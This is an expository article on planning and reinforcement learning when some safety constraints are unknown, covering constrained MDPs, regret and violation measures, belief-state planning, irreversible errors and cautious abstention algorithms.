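# Planning when some constraints are unknown

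## What does it mean to plan with constraints that are not all known?

Planning under unknown constraints means choosing a sequence of actions that earns as much reward as possible while respecting a set of conditions, not all of which the planner knows at the start. Researchers study it mainly within safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents that must learn from experience without doing damage as they learn. It also has roots in control theory and operations research.

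A planetary rover is a common example. Wachi and Sui (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a rover bound for Mars has no high-resolution images of the terrain at launch. After landing, it takes close-up images, and operators on Earth use them to judge which positions are safe. Without the operators, the rover would have to find hazards itself without driving into them. It also couldn't treat safety as its only objective, because the safest behaviour is often to stay where it is.

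### The model, with a robot and a rug

In a simpler example, a household robot in the hall has to take a cup to the kitchen. The route across the living-room rug takes two moves, and the route along the corridor takes three. The robot's wheels are dirty, so each crossing soils the rug.

The usual model for such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (here, the robot's positions), actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$, which depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The planner discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 10 for the move into the kitchen,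 the rug route is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the corridor $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, so a robot that maximizes only reward will always take the rug.

A constrained MDP adds one or more costs $c_i(s,a)$, each with a limit $d_i$ on its expected discounted total. If driving over the rug has a cost of 1, the rug route has a discounted cost of 0.9 and the corridor has a cost of 0. Suppose the household sets the limit at 0.45.

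The standard source on such problems is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). According to Routledge, its publisher, the book studies a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput. Its central device is the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state:

$$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big].$$

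Conventions differ slightly. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) multiplies the count by $1-\gamma$, which makes it sum to one. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, do not discount at all and use the long-run share of time instead. In every version the expected totals of reward and cost become plain weighted sums of $q$, and the planning problem becomes a linear program:

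$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{q \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,q(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{a} q(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s',\\
& \sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,q(s,a) \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The equality is flow conservation, which means that the visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Without it, a solver could count visits to the kitchen without ever sending the robot down either route. The planner turns a solution back into a policy with $\pi(a\mid s) = q(s,a)/\sum_{a'} q(s,a')$. Any action will do in states where the denominator is zero, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, because the policy never reaches them.

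If the robot chooses the rug with probability $x$ in the hall, its expected reward is $8.1 + 0.9x$ and its expected cost is $0.9x$. The cost limit of 0.45 allows $x$ up to one half, so the best policy is to choose the rug with that probability, which gives an expected reward of 8.55.

It is normal for the answer to such a problem to involve a coin flip. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, stress that there may be no optimal policy without randomness, and that the usual way of solving an MDP, working backwards and picking the best action in each state, can fail. It can fail because the better route depends on how much of the allowance the policy uses elsewhere, while working backwards accounts only for what lies ahead of each state. The linear program also gives a dual variable for each limit, which measures how much more the robot can earn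 per unit increase in that limit. Raising the robot's limit by 0.1 lets it earn 0.1 more, so the dual variable here is 1. A large family of learning algorithms works by adjusting these variables as evidence comes in about how much of each limit actions use.

### Limits on a total and limits at every step

The coin-tossing policy meets its limit exactly, but it drives over the rug on half of its trips on average, and each of those trips would break a household rule of "never drive on the rug". A limit on an expected total lets bad steps average out against good ones, and unlucky runs against lucky ones. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) instead sets a limit at every step, so low cost at one step cannot make up for excess cost at another. Discounting makes the two kinds of limit differ even more, since with $\gamma = 0.9$ a hazard twenty steps into the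 run counts about 0.12 times as much as the same hazard at the start.

A policy can meet a limit on average and still exceed it in many episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny MDP in which going left earns reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. Suppose the limit is 4 units. A policy that goes left with probability 0.8 each time does 4 units of damage on average, so it meets the limit in expectation, but it does more than 4 units in about 33% of episodes ($0.8^5$). If the limit must hold with probability one, the best policy is to go left exactly four times and then right. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this, because the state does not record how many times it has gone left. Castellano and colleagues propose adding the remaining damage budget to the state.

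Several intermediate forms lie between these two poles, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count seven in common use in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Some limit the expected total cost, the expected time in unsafe states, or the expected cost at each step. One limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The rest require a total, or every step, to stay within bounds with probability one. Some of these imply others. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps there, so limiting that number to 0.01 also limits the probability to 1%. The converse is false, since a robot with a 1% chance of getting stuck in a puddle for fifty steps spends half a step there on average. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a well-chosen cost can guarantee a limit on probability,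 although the two formulations are not equivalent. The stricter forms usually reduce reward, and Wachi and colleagues say the choice depends on the level of safety the application needs.

### What may be missing, and what the agent gets to see

So far the planner could write down every cost, limit and transition probability. Any of them may be missing.

Researchers most often treat the cost function as the unknown. Zheng and Ratliff assume a rover that knows how its actions move it but not how safe each place is. Wachi and Sui require an unknown safety function $g(s)$ to stay above a threshold $h$ at every step, and they regard this problem as intractable without two further assumptions. The first is that the agent knows some starting states are safe, since otherwise it could not justify any first move. The second is that $g$ varies smoothly enough for a measurement at one state to give information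 about nearby states. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still assumes an initial set of safe states, because without one the agent could not certify any state as safe at time zero.

The limit may be unknown too. The robot might know that tracks on the rug count against it, but not how many are too many. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats the cost function and its limit as a single unknown, and absorbs the limit into the learned cost so that the new limit is zero.

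In other cases the agent knows the rule but not which actions would break it. The household has said that the vase must stay whole, but the robot does not know whether brushing against the table will topple it. The robot is missing knowledge of the transitions, that is, which state follows each action. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, argue that safe exploration is almost impossible with no prior model of the transitions, since the agent could discover a dangerous one only by undergoing it. They therefore start from an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action, and they require that the set always contain the true next state.

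Sometimes the robot has a list of things it could disturb (the rug, the vase, the papers on the desk) and knows that some are off limits, but not which. Ten doubtful items allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different sets of rules, and a planner can in principle assign a probability to each and use those probabilities to plan. Planning is harder when the list is incomplete. If nobody thought of the charging cable behind the sofa, the robot has no entry for it to be uncertain about, and more data about the listed items will not add one.

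How much this ignorance matters depends on what the agent can observe. In Efroni and colleagues' setting, the transitions, rewards and costs are all unknown, but each action returns a random cost between 0 and 1, so the agent can gradually learn the mean by repeating the action. This is a reasonable way to learn about tracks on a rug but a bad way to learn about vases, because each sample means a broken vase. Other agents can ask a person or watch a demonstration by someone who knows the rules. Some get a weaker signal, such as a person's preference between two pieces of behaviour. Others get no signal at all, so an agent that pulls a cable out of its socket observes no cost.

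### Three standards of success

Under the most lenient standard, only the final policy must be feasible, meaning that it satisfies all the true constraints, and violations during learning don't count. This is enough in a good simulator, where, as Yang and colleagues observe, failures have no real-world consequences, but not for a robot learning in somebody's house. Surveys and comparisons therefore record safety during training separately from safety of the final policy. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), for example, lists them in separate columns.

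A more demanding standard allows some violation during learning but requires the total to stay small, which usually means sublinear, or growing more slowly than the number of episodes. If total violation grows like the square root of that number, then going from 100 episodes to 10,000 multiplies the total by ten and divides the average per episode by ten. The average tends to zero, but the total still grows without bound, which is acceptable only when violations are minor, such as dirtying a rug.

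The strictest standard allows no violation at any time, with high probability. Zheng and Ratliff call an algorithm δ-safe if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy it executes keeps within the cost limits. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) allows an agent to perform poorly while it learns but requires it to be safe in every episode. To meet this standard from the first episode, algorithms often start from a safe baseline policy, which is a policy already known to satisfy the constraints. One of the algorithms in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a policy that is known to be safe but whose exact costs are unknown. It estimates those costs before exploring further, and with high probability every policy it executes is safe.

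Whether a policy is safe by this last standard depends on the constraint in use. Under the limit of 0.45, the coin-tossing robot is δ-safe for any δ, but the rug still gets dirty. The guarantee covers everything the agent does only when the constraint applies at every step, as in Wachi and Sui's problem.

### Regret and violation

Regret is the reward lost while learning, compared with a stated reference policy, normally the best feasible one, $\pi^*$. Violation is the amount by which the agent breaks a constraint. Write $V_r^{\pi}$ and $V_{c_i}^{\pi}$ for the expected total reward and cost of a policy, and $\pi_k$ for the policy in episode $k$. Over $K$ episodes,

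$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi_k}\big), \qquad \text{Violation}(K) = \max_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_{c_i}^{\pi_k} - d_i\big).$$

In both sums, good episodes can cancel out bad ones. The stronger versions count only the positive part of each term, so an episode with a surplus contributes zero and cannot offset another. The figures for 100 trips of the household robot are as follows.

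| Behaviour | Regret | Violation | Regret, positive parts only | Violation, positive parts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the rug | −45 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Always the corridor | 45 | −45 | 45 | 0 |
| Rug and corridor on alternate trips | 0 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Coin toss on every trip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows why regret and violation are reported together. A robot that ignores the constraint has negative regret because it outperforms the best feasible policy by breaking a rule that policy follows. Efroni and colleagues make the same observation about their setting. Violation alone is just as uninformative, since a robot that never leaves its charger has zero violation.

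The third row needs careful reading because alternating between the routes soils the rug on 50 trips and the coin does so on 50 trips on average, yet the stronger measure penalises only the alternation. So when the limit is on an expected total, a difference between the two measures does not always mean a difference in damage. The difference between the measures matters more when the mistakes come first. If the robot soils the rug on 50 trips while it is learning and avoids it on the next 50, the sum is also zero, but by then the rug may be past cleaning.

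In 2020 Efroni and colleagues could bound the positive parts only for algorithms that solve a linear program in each episode. For algorithms that adjust a penalty instead, which need less computation, they could bound only sums in which positive and negative terms cancel. They left open whether these algorithms could do better, and later work has shown that they can. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) obtains a bound without cancellation by raising the penalty only when the estimated violation is positive. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) keeps the positive-part violation constant apart from logarithmic factors, but its regret bound grows as $T^{5/6}$ in the number of episodes $T$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ in the 2020 results.

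A designer can often trade reward against constraint violations directly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses planning with a limit slightly looser than the true one, which accepts a small violation, and with a slightly tighter one, which gives up reward to stay within the true limit. But a method can also do worse on both. In simulations of a quadrotor and a building, *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) compares its method with one whose weight on the constraint swings about three times as widely. The other method exceeds the budget about four times as often on the quadrotor and nine times as often on the building, and it also earns less reward. The wider swings make it too cautious at some times and not cautious enough at others.

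Both measures require an evaluator who knows the true constraints. The reference policy $\pi^*$ must satisfy all of them, including those unknown to the agent, so the agent cannot compute its own regret. A hazard that nobody has listed as a constraint adds nothing to the measured violation, however often the agent encounters it.

Different kinds of ignorance, with different kinds of feedback, suit different sorts of method:

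| What the agent does not know | What it can observe | Sort of method that suits |
|---|---|---|
| How safe each place is | Noisy safety readings where it goes, from a start it knows to be safe | Widen the safe region a little at a time and stay inside it |
| Which transitions lead to a known hazard | The outcomes of actions taken inside the safe region | Act only where every outcome still thought possible is safe, and refine the model |
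| How much each action costs on average | Noisy costs over many episodes | Estimate the costs while planning, with a safety margin if violations matter |
| Which items on a known list are off limits | A person's answers | Ask about the items that would change the plan |
| What to do in an unfamiliar state where a mistake may be permanent | The action a mentor would take there | Hand over to the mentor, and act alone where the situation is familiar |
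| A cost function and limit that nobody has written down | Demonstrations, or preferences between behaviours | Infer the constraint from what people do and avoid |
| Whether the list of hazards is complete | Nothing, or a surprise after the event | Avoid large or irreversible changes that the task does not need |

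## Why does an unknown constraint upset ordinary optimisation?

A planner that does not know about a constraint solves the problem without it. Let $F$ be the set of policies that satisfy all the true constraints, and $G$ the set that satisfy the constraints the planner knows about. Every policy in $F$ is also in $G$, because removing a constraint cannot rule out a policy. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy $\pi$, $V_F$ the highest value in $F$, and $V_G$ the highest value in $G$.

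Suppose that leaving out the constraint raises the best attainable value, so that $V_G > V_F$, and take any optimum $\hat\pi$ of the reduced problem. Then

$$V(\hat\pi) = V_G > V_F \ge V(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \pi \in F,$$

so $\hat\pi$ is not in $F$. It satisfies everything on the list, so it must break something that is not on the list. The argument covers every optimum, whichever algorithm finds it, and any number of missing constraints.

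For the household robot, dropping the limit on the rug raises the best attainable reward from 8.55 to 9, and the only policy worth 9 takes the rug on every trip. Near-optimal policies also break the limit if they are worth more than 8.55, so a strong optimiser will choose a forbidden policy, though a weak one might not. If $V_G = V_F$, the missing rule does less harm because at least one optimal policy is still feasible, but the planner may pick one that isn't.

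Errors about reward behave differently. Suppose the planner knows every constraint, but its estimate $\hat V$ of each policy's reward may be off by up to $\varepsilon$. If $\hat\pi$ now maximises $\hat V$ over $F$, and $\pi^*$ is the best feasible policy, then

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge \hat V(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon \ge \hat V(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \ge V(\pi^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

Optimisation favours policies that the planner overrates, but the resulting loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ and shrinks as the estimates improve. The harm from breaking a missing constraint has no such bound. It may not appear in the reward at all, and better reward estimates only help the planner find the forbidden policy.

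An unknown constraint can upset optimisation even if it forbids few policies. If one route in a thousand is off limits, a planner that picks routes at random will take it on about one trip in a thousand, but a planner that optimises for speed will take it every time if it is the quickest. The forbidden route often will be the quickest, because people seldom make rules against things nobody has a reason to do.

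### Two routes and a doubtful rule

A planner that suspects a missing constraint can at least account for that possibility. Suppose a short route has a reward of 10, a long one has a reward of 6, and the short route has a 0.1 probability of being off limits. Five familiar decision rules give the following results.

| Rule | Route | Expected reward | What the planner must bring to it |
|---|---|---|---|
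| Subtract a penalty $M$ for a violation | Short if $M < 40$, long if $M > 40$ | $10 - 0.1M$ or 6 | The price of a violation |
| Allow at most a 5% chance of violation | Long | 6 | The tolerance |
| Allow at most a 20% chance of violation | Short | 10 | The tolerance |
| Plan for the worst case | Long | 6 | A view of which possibilities count |
| Pay 1 to ask first | Short if the answer is yes, otherwise long | 8.6 | Someone who knows, and a reason to care |

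The choice under the penalty rule changes at $M = 40$, where $10 - 0.1M = 6$. The value of asking is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6 - 1 = 8.6$, assuming the answer is always right.

The task supplied two rewards and a probability, which are not enough to choose a route under any rule in the table. Someone must also decide how bad a violation is or how much risk is tolerable. Worst-case planning needs no penalty for violations and ignores the 0.1 probability, but it would give the same answer if the probability were one in a billion, so someone must still decide which remote possibilities to leave out. The answer under the 5% rule also depends on whether the planner may choose between the routes at random. If so, it can take the short one half the time, which keeps the overall chance of violation at 5% and earns 8 on average.

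Whether asking is worth the fee also depends on the penalty for a violation. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes the expected value of perfect information as an upper bound on what any survey is worth. Under the worst-case rule or the 5% rule (without the coin), that bound is $9.6 - 6 = 3.6$. Under a penalty $M$ between 4 and 40, it is $0.1M - 0.4$, so a fee of 1 is worthwhile only if $M$ is above 14. If $M$ is below 4, the planner would take the short route even if it knew that doing so broke a rule, so the answer is worth nothing.

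The 20% rule can give information a negative value. Without asking, the planner takes the short route and counts a reward of 10. With a free and perfect answer, it has to take the long route one time in ten, so it expects only 9.6, and the information is worth −0.4. A survey that settles the matter half the time and otherwise reveals nothing is worth −0.2. R. A. Blau published an example with this pattern in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) and called it an apparent dilemma, because information had negative value and perfect information was worth even less than a sample. A published reply, *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, restates both parts and describes the dilemma as one Blau believes he has found.

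In the two-route case, the oddity comes from counting the full 10 on trips that break the rule. A planner that looks must give up a reward it would have kept by not looking. If violations are penalised, free information can never have negative value, because the planner can always ignore it. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* criticises limits on the chance of violation more broadly. It compares them with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner counts the loss from whatever it must do once the uncertainty resolves, and concludes that the chance limits are seriously deficient as a way of modelling decisions. That is a good argument for setting a penalty, but it doesn't show whether the penalty should be 14 or 40.

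### Small risks over many steps

A tolerance that seems strict for one decision can be loose for a long plan. If an agent takes a 1% risk at each of 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

To keep the whole run at 1%, it would have to hold each step to about 0.01%.

Doubt about a rule is usually not independent from step to step. If the short route is off limits today, it will be off limits tomorrow. When there is a 10% chance that it is off limits, an agent that takes it on 100 trips has a 10% chance of breaking the rule 100 times and a 90% chance of never breaking it. The expected number of violations is 10. It would also be 10 if each trip carried a separate 10% risk, but the chance of avoiding any violation would then be $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. A planner that has only a risk figure for each step cannot distinguish these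 two cases.

Because risk builds up, it is also hard to label individual states or actions as safe. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call a policy safe if an agent recalled at an arbitrary moment could still get home with at least a probability that the user chooses. In their small example, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One meets a safety level of 0.8, while the other repeats a slightly risky move until it ends, with probability one, in a state it can never leave. The danger of the shared state depends on what the agent does there and how many times, so they define safety for whole policies. They also prove that deciding whether any policy meets a chosen level is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

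### The constraint as a hidden state

A planner can handle correlated uncertainty properly by treating the unknown constraint as a hidden part of the state. Let $\theta$ be the true set of constraints. The agent's position changes as it moves while $\theta$ stays fixed, and the agent occasionally observes something that depends on $\theta$. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives only indirect evidence about the state.

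The agent keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possible set of rules, and updates it by Bayes' rule after taking action $a$ and observing $o$:

$$b^{a,o}(\theta) = \frac{P(o \mid a, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(o \mid a, \theta')\, b(\theta')}.$$

It then plans as if the belief were an ordinary, visible state. Leaving the agent's position out of the notation, the best value satisfies

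$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[ r(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\, V(b^{a,o}) \Big],$$

where $r(b,a)$ is the expected reward minus any expected penalty. An action can score well through its immediate reward or through the better decisions it makes possible later, so the agent doesn't need a separate instruction to be curious. A question is simply an action that costs something now and changes $b$.

In the two-route example with a penalty of 40, no discounting, and an informant who is right only 85% of the time, either route is worth 6 if the agent doesn't ask. If it asks, it hears "allowed" with probability 0.78. The chance that the short route is forbidden then drops to about 1.9%, and that route is worth about 9.2. The agent hears "forbidden" with probability 0.22, and the chance rises to about 39%. The short route is still more likely to be allowed than not, but the penalty makes the long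 route the better choice. Asking is therefore worth about 7.5 after the fee of 1. Solving the equation also shows that the best plan is to ask only once. After "allowed", even a perfect second answer would add less than the fee. After "forbidden", asking again is worth about 5.9, slightly less than the 6 from taking the long route.

The belief has to represent the full range of possibilities, because averages can mislead. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely versions of the world, where an unsafe policy looks safe to a planner that uses the average transition probabilities. In another of their examples, a way back from a particular place always exists, but the action needed to return differs between the two versions. Going there is unsafe because the agent can't tell which version it is in, so it doesn't know which action to take.

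All this is straightforward with two routes and one question, but with the household's ten doubtful items, a belief is a list of 1,024 probabilities, each of which can vary continuously. With five actions and two observations per step, there are also $10^{10}$ possible histories after ten steps. Most problems of practical size are intractable to solve exactly, and for some objectives over an unlimited horizon, no algorithm can solve every case. Practical planners therefore approximate, for example by considering only a sample of the beliefs that the agent could reach from its current one.

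Engineers who control vehicles and machines face the same difficulty in dual control, which means pursuing a goal while reducing uncertainty about the system. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes the usual shortcut, which is to add a weighted bonus for exploration to the objective. If the weight is too large, the mission suffers, and if it is too small, the system learns little. Worst-case planning needs no weight but is overly conservative, because it ignores what the system could learn on the way. The paper's planner first computes a backup trajectory that is safe for every parameter value still possible. It then looks for detours that would reduce the uncertainty, rejects those that it cannot verify as safe or that would exceed the budget set for the mission, and takes the most informative of the rest.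 If none qualifies, it follows the backup. The user sets the budget, which is probably easier to justify than a weight, but the planner also needs bounds on the unknown parameters before it starts.

### Optimism and irreversible errors

Most learning algorithms avoid planning over beliefs by using a simpler principle, optimism under uncertainty. The agent treats an action it knows little about as if it were as good as the evidence allows. It then either earns the reward or learns that the action is not good and stops taking it. The well-known R-MAX algorithm gives every poorly known transition a bonus equal to the largest reward in the problem, which draws the agent towards whatever it has not yet tried.

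The argument for optimism is that the total loss from learning is limited. Suppose there are 50 unfamiliar actions, the agent needs 20 trials to judge each, and a bad trial loses at most 1. Then learning loses at most 1,000 in total, and the average loss tends to zero over a long enough run. But this works only if the loss from each error is bounded and the agent can carry on afterwards. In an MDP, the usual guarantee is ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present this as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. For example, a helicopter that is learning to fly cannot recover on its own from a crash. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that good results hold under a weaker condition, that the agent can get from every state to the states that the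 optimal policy keeps returning to. Fatal states violate this condition too, because the agent cannot leave them.

An optimistic agent with unknown constraints treats everything as allowed until it has evidence otherwise. In the two-route example, the agent takes the short route straight away, and if that route is off limits, it learns this by breaking the rule.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general version of the problem. They consider asymptotically optimal agents. Roughly, this means that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best attainable from its current situation. They assume that the true environment offers no way to secure nearly maximal reward forever. Such an agent can never rule out that some neglected course of action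 is better, so it has to keep trying everything. If it keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, and has at least some fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of doing so each time, its probability of surviving $N$ of them is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which tends to zero. So with probability one, either the agent is eventually destroyed or those opportunities disappear for good. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer harm itself has lost much of its power to act.

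The theorem depends on the range of environments the agent must be ready for. It does not apply to an agent that can rule out some environments in advance, such as those where the cliff edge is worth investigating. But such an agent relies on knowledge that it did not get from exploring.

### Heaven or Hell

A smaller example shows why some such knowledge is necessary. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes two environments in which only the first action matters. In one, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and action 1 leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Over $m$ steps, an agent that knows which environment it is in earns $m$. An agent that doesn't know will earn nothing in one of the two environments, whichever action it chooses. Tossing a coin earns an average of $m/2$ in either environment, so the expected regret still grows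 in proportion to $m$. After one step the agent can tell which environment it is in, but its later actions can't change the reward.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and sorts research on learning in MDPs by which of three kinds of assumption it uses to avoid the problem.

*Errors are recoverable.* Many papers assume that the agent returns to the start after each episode, or that it can reach every state from every other. Some instead measure success against the best the agent could do from its present position. An agent that has entered Hell then counts as optimal, because nothing it could do there would be better.

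The agent may know from the start either exactly which actions would be catastrophic or one policy that is entirely safe. In the second case, the setting usually also resets the agent periodically.

A mentor can show the agent what to do in an unfamiliar state. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this help is enough to keep regret low even as the agent asks for it less and less often.

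*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defends the change in how success is measured. The new measure counts the wrong choice at the start as one mistake instead of $m$ lost rewards. This is in a sense fairer, since we shouldn't blame an agent too much for a decision it had too little information to get right. That is reasonable for ranking learning algorithms, but it's a poor reason to deploy one where a mistake could be irreversible. Plaut and colleagues object on those grounds, since a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

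The problem becomes easy with a small change that lets the agent learn which end is which before choosing one. *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents* (2023) uses a version from 1998 in which heaven gives a reward of 1, hell gives −1, each step gives −0.01, and one tile shows which end is heaven. The agent needs only two internal states to remember what it saw until it reaches the fork. Guessing earns zero on average before step penalties, so even a 90-step detour to read the tile would be better than guessing. When the only evidence about a hazard comes from the hazard itself, belief-state planning can still compute the best gamble, but it can't resolve the uncertainty before the agent commits.

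### Learning when to abstain

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no clue and nobody to ask, but can always decline to act. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input $x_t$, a point in $n$-dimensional space, and either abstains or commits. If it abstains, it earns 0 and learns nothing about what committing would have earned. If it commits, it follows an existing policy and earns a reward $r(x_t,1)$, which it observes with some noise. This reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The inputs are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, so the agent's actions don't affect later inputs.

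Two assumptions make learning possible. The first is that the existing policy does well on familiar inputs, which correspond to the origin, so $r(0,1) > 0$. The second is that the reward from committing is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The distance $\lVert x\rVert$ from the origin therefore measures both how unfamiliar an input is and how badly committing could turn out. Regret is measured against a policy that makes the better choice in every round.

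Liaw and Plaut first prove that an agent needs caution. Suppose the distribution has tails so heavy that the average distance $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert$ is infinite, and let $r(x,1) = 1 - L\lVert x\rVert$. An algorithm that always commits in the first round could have had 0 by abstaining, so its expected regret is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[0 - (1 - L\lVert x_1\rVert)\big] = L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x_1\rVert - 1 = \infty.$$

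Nothing the agent learns later can make up for this. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first commitment, or committing with some constant probability, doesn't help if the agent ignores how unfamiliar the input is. Standard bandit algorithms, which begin by trying every option once, have the same problem.

Caution can't solve everything, however. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$ from the origin. A fair coin decides between a good world, where committing always earns 1, and a bad world, where it earns $1 - LT$. Until the agent commits, it sees the same thing in both worlds, so its decision whether ever to commit can't depend on which one it is in. If it commits at least once, then with probability one half it is in the bad world and has regret of at least $LT - 1$. If it never commits, then with probability one half it is in the good world and has lost $T$. Whatever mixture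 of the two it follows,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}] \ge \min\Big(\frac{LT-1}{2},\ \frac{T}{2}\Big),$$

which grows in proportion to $T$, so in at least one of the worlds no algorithm achieves sublinear regret. With $L = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the average is at least 499.5. This is Heaven or Hell again with a safe exit added, and the exit isn't good enough, because in the good world the agent loses everything by using it.

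The construction moves the inputs further out as the horizon grows. For any fixed distribution the position is better, and Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm with sublinear expected regret:

1. Draw a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin, and divide space into cubes of side $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$. The cubes that touch the ball form the trusted region.
2. If the input falls outside the trusted region, abstain.
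3. If it falls in a trusted cube, take the average reward observed there so far, and add a margin for noise and a margin $L\sqrt{n}\,w$ for variation within the cube. If the total is below zero, abstain. The agent will then abstain in that cube for good.
4. Otherwise commit, observe the reward and update the average for that cube.

Inside the trusted region, the agent follows ordinary optimism and keeps committing until the evidence shows that a cube is bad. Its only caution is the limit on the region's radius. In one dimension with $T = 500{,}000$ and $r(x,1) = 1 - |x|$, the region is a ball of radius about 13, so the worst single commitment loses about 12, which the agent can absorb over half a million rounds. A bigger ball would increase both the possible gain and the loss from each mistake.

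The regret comes from three places. A clearly bad cube costs at most about $1/w$ before the agent closes it, ignoring logarithms, and there are about $1/w^n$ cubes, which makes $w^{-(n+1)}$ in total. Cubes whose average reward is close to zero may never close, but they cost only about $w$ per round, or $wT$ overall. Choosing $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$ makes these two amounts equal. Finally, each input outside the ball costs at most 1 in missed reward. Let $\bar\nu(R)$ be the probability that an input lies at distance $R$ or more, and let $\sigma^2$ measure the noise. Liaw and Plaut prove that, up to a constant factor, the expected regret is at most $A + B$, where

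$$A = (\ln T)^{n+1}\,T^{\,1-1/(n+2)}\,(\sigma^2 + L), \qquad B = \bar\nu(\ln T)\,T.$$ For any fixed distribution $\bar\nu(\ln T)$ tends to zero, so both terms are sublinear. They can be only just sublinear. If the probability of distant inputs falls off like $1/R$, the second term is of order $T/\ln T$, which for a million rounds is about 7% of them.

The dependence on dimension is worse. The exponent is $2/3$ with one input feature, $11/12$ with ten and $101/102$ with a hundred. An agent that never acts has regret of at most $T$, so the first term of the bound is useful in practice only once it falls below $T$. With the constants set to one, this takes about 24 million rounds for one feature and about $10^{390}$ for ten. The bound may well be loose, but it offers no practical assurance for an agent that sees camera images. Liaw and Plaut say that it is most meaningful in low dimensions,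 and that they don't expect future work to remove the dependence entirely.

Liaw and Plaut compare the cautious algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard optimistic algorithm for Lipschitz bandits. Their simulations are one-dimensional, with ten runs per setting and up to 500,000 rounds per run. When committing always earns 1, the cautious and optimistic algorithms both do well. When the reward is $1 - |x|$ and the inputs are Gaussian, the optimistic algorithm still does well because very unfamiliar inputs are rare. When the inputs come from a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails make extreme values fairly common, the optimistic algorithm does terribly, while the cautious one still learns where to commit. So caution helps when the agent will meet inputs far outside its experience and acting on them could be disastrous. Liaw and Plaut offer these runs as illustrations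 and don't test other risk-sensitive algorithms because they found none that allowed a fair comparison.

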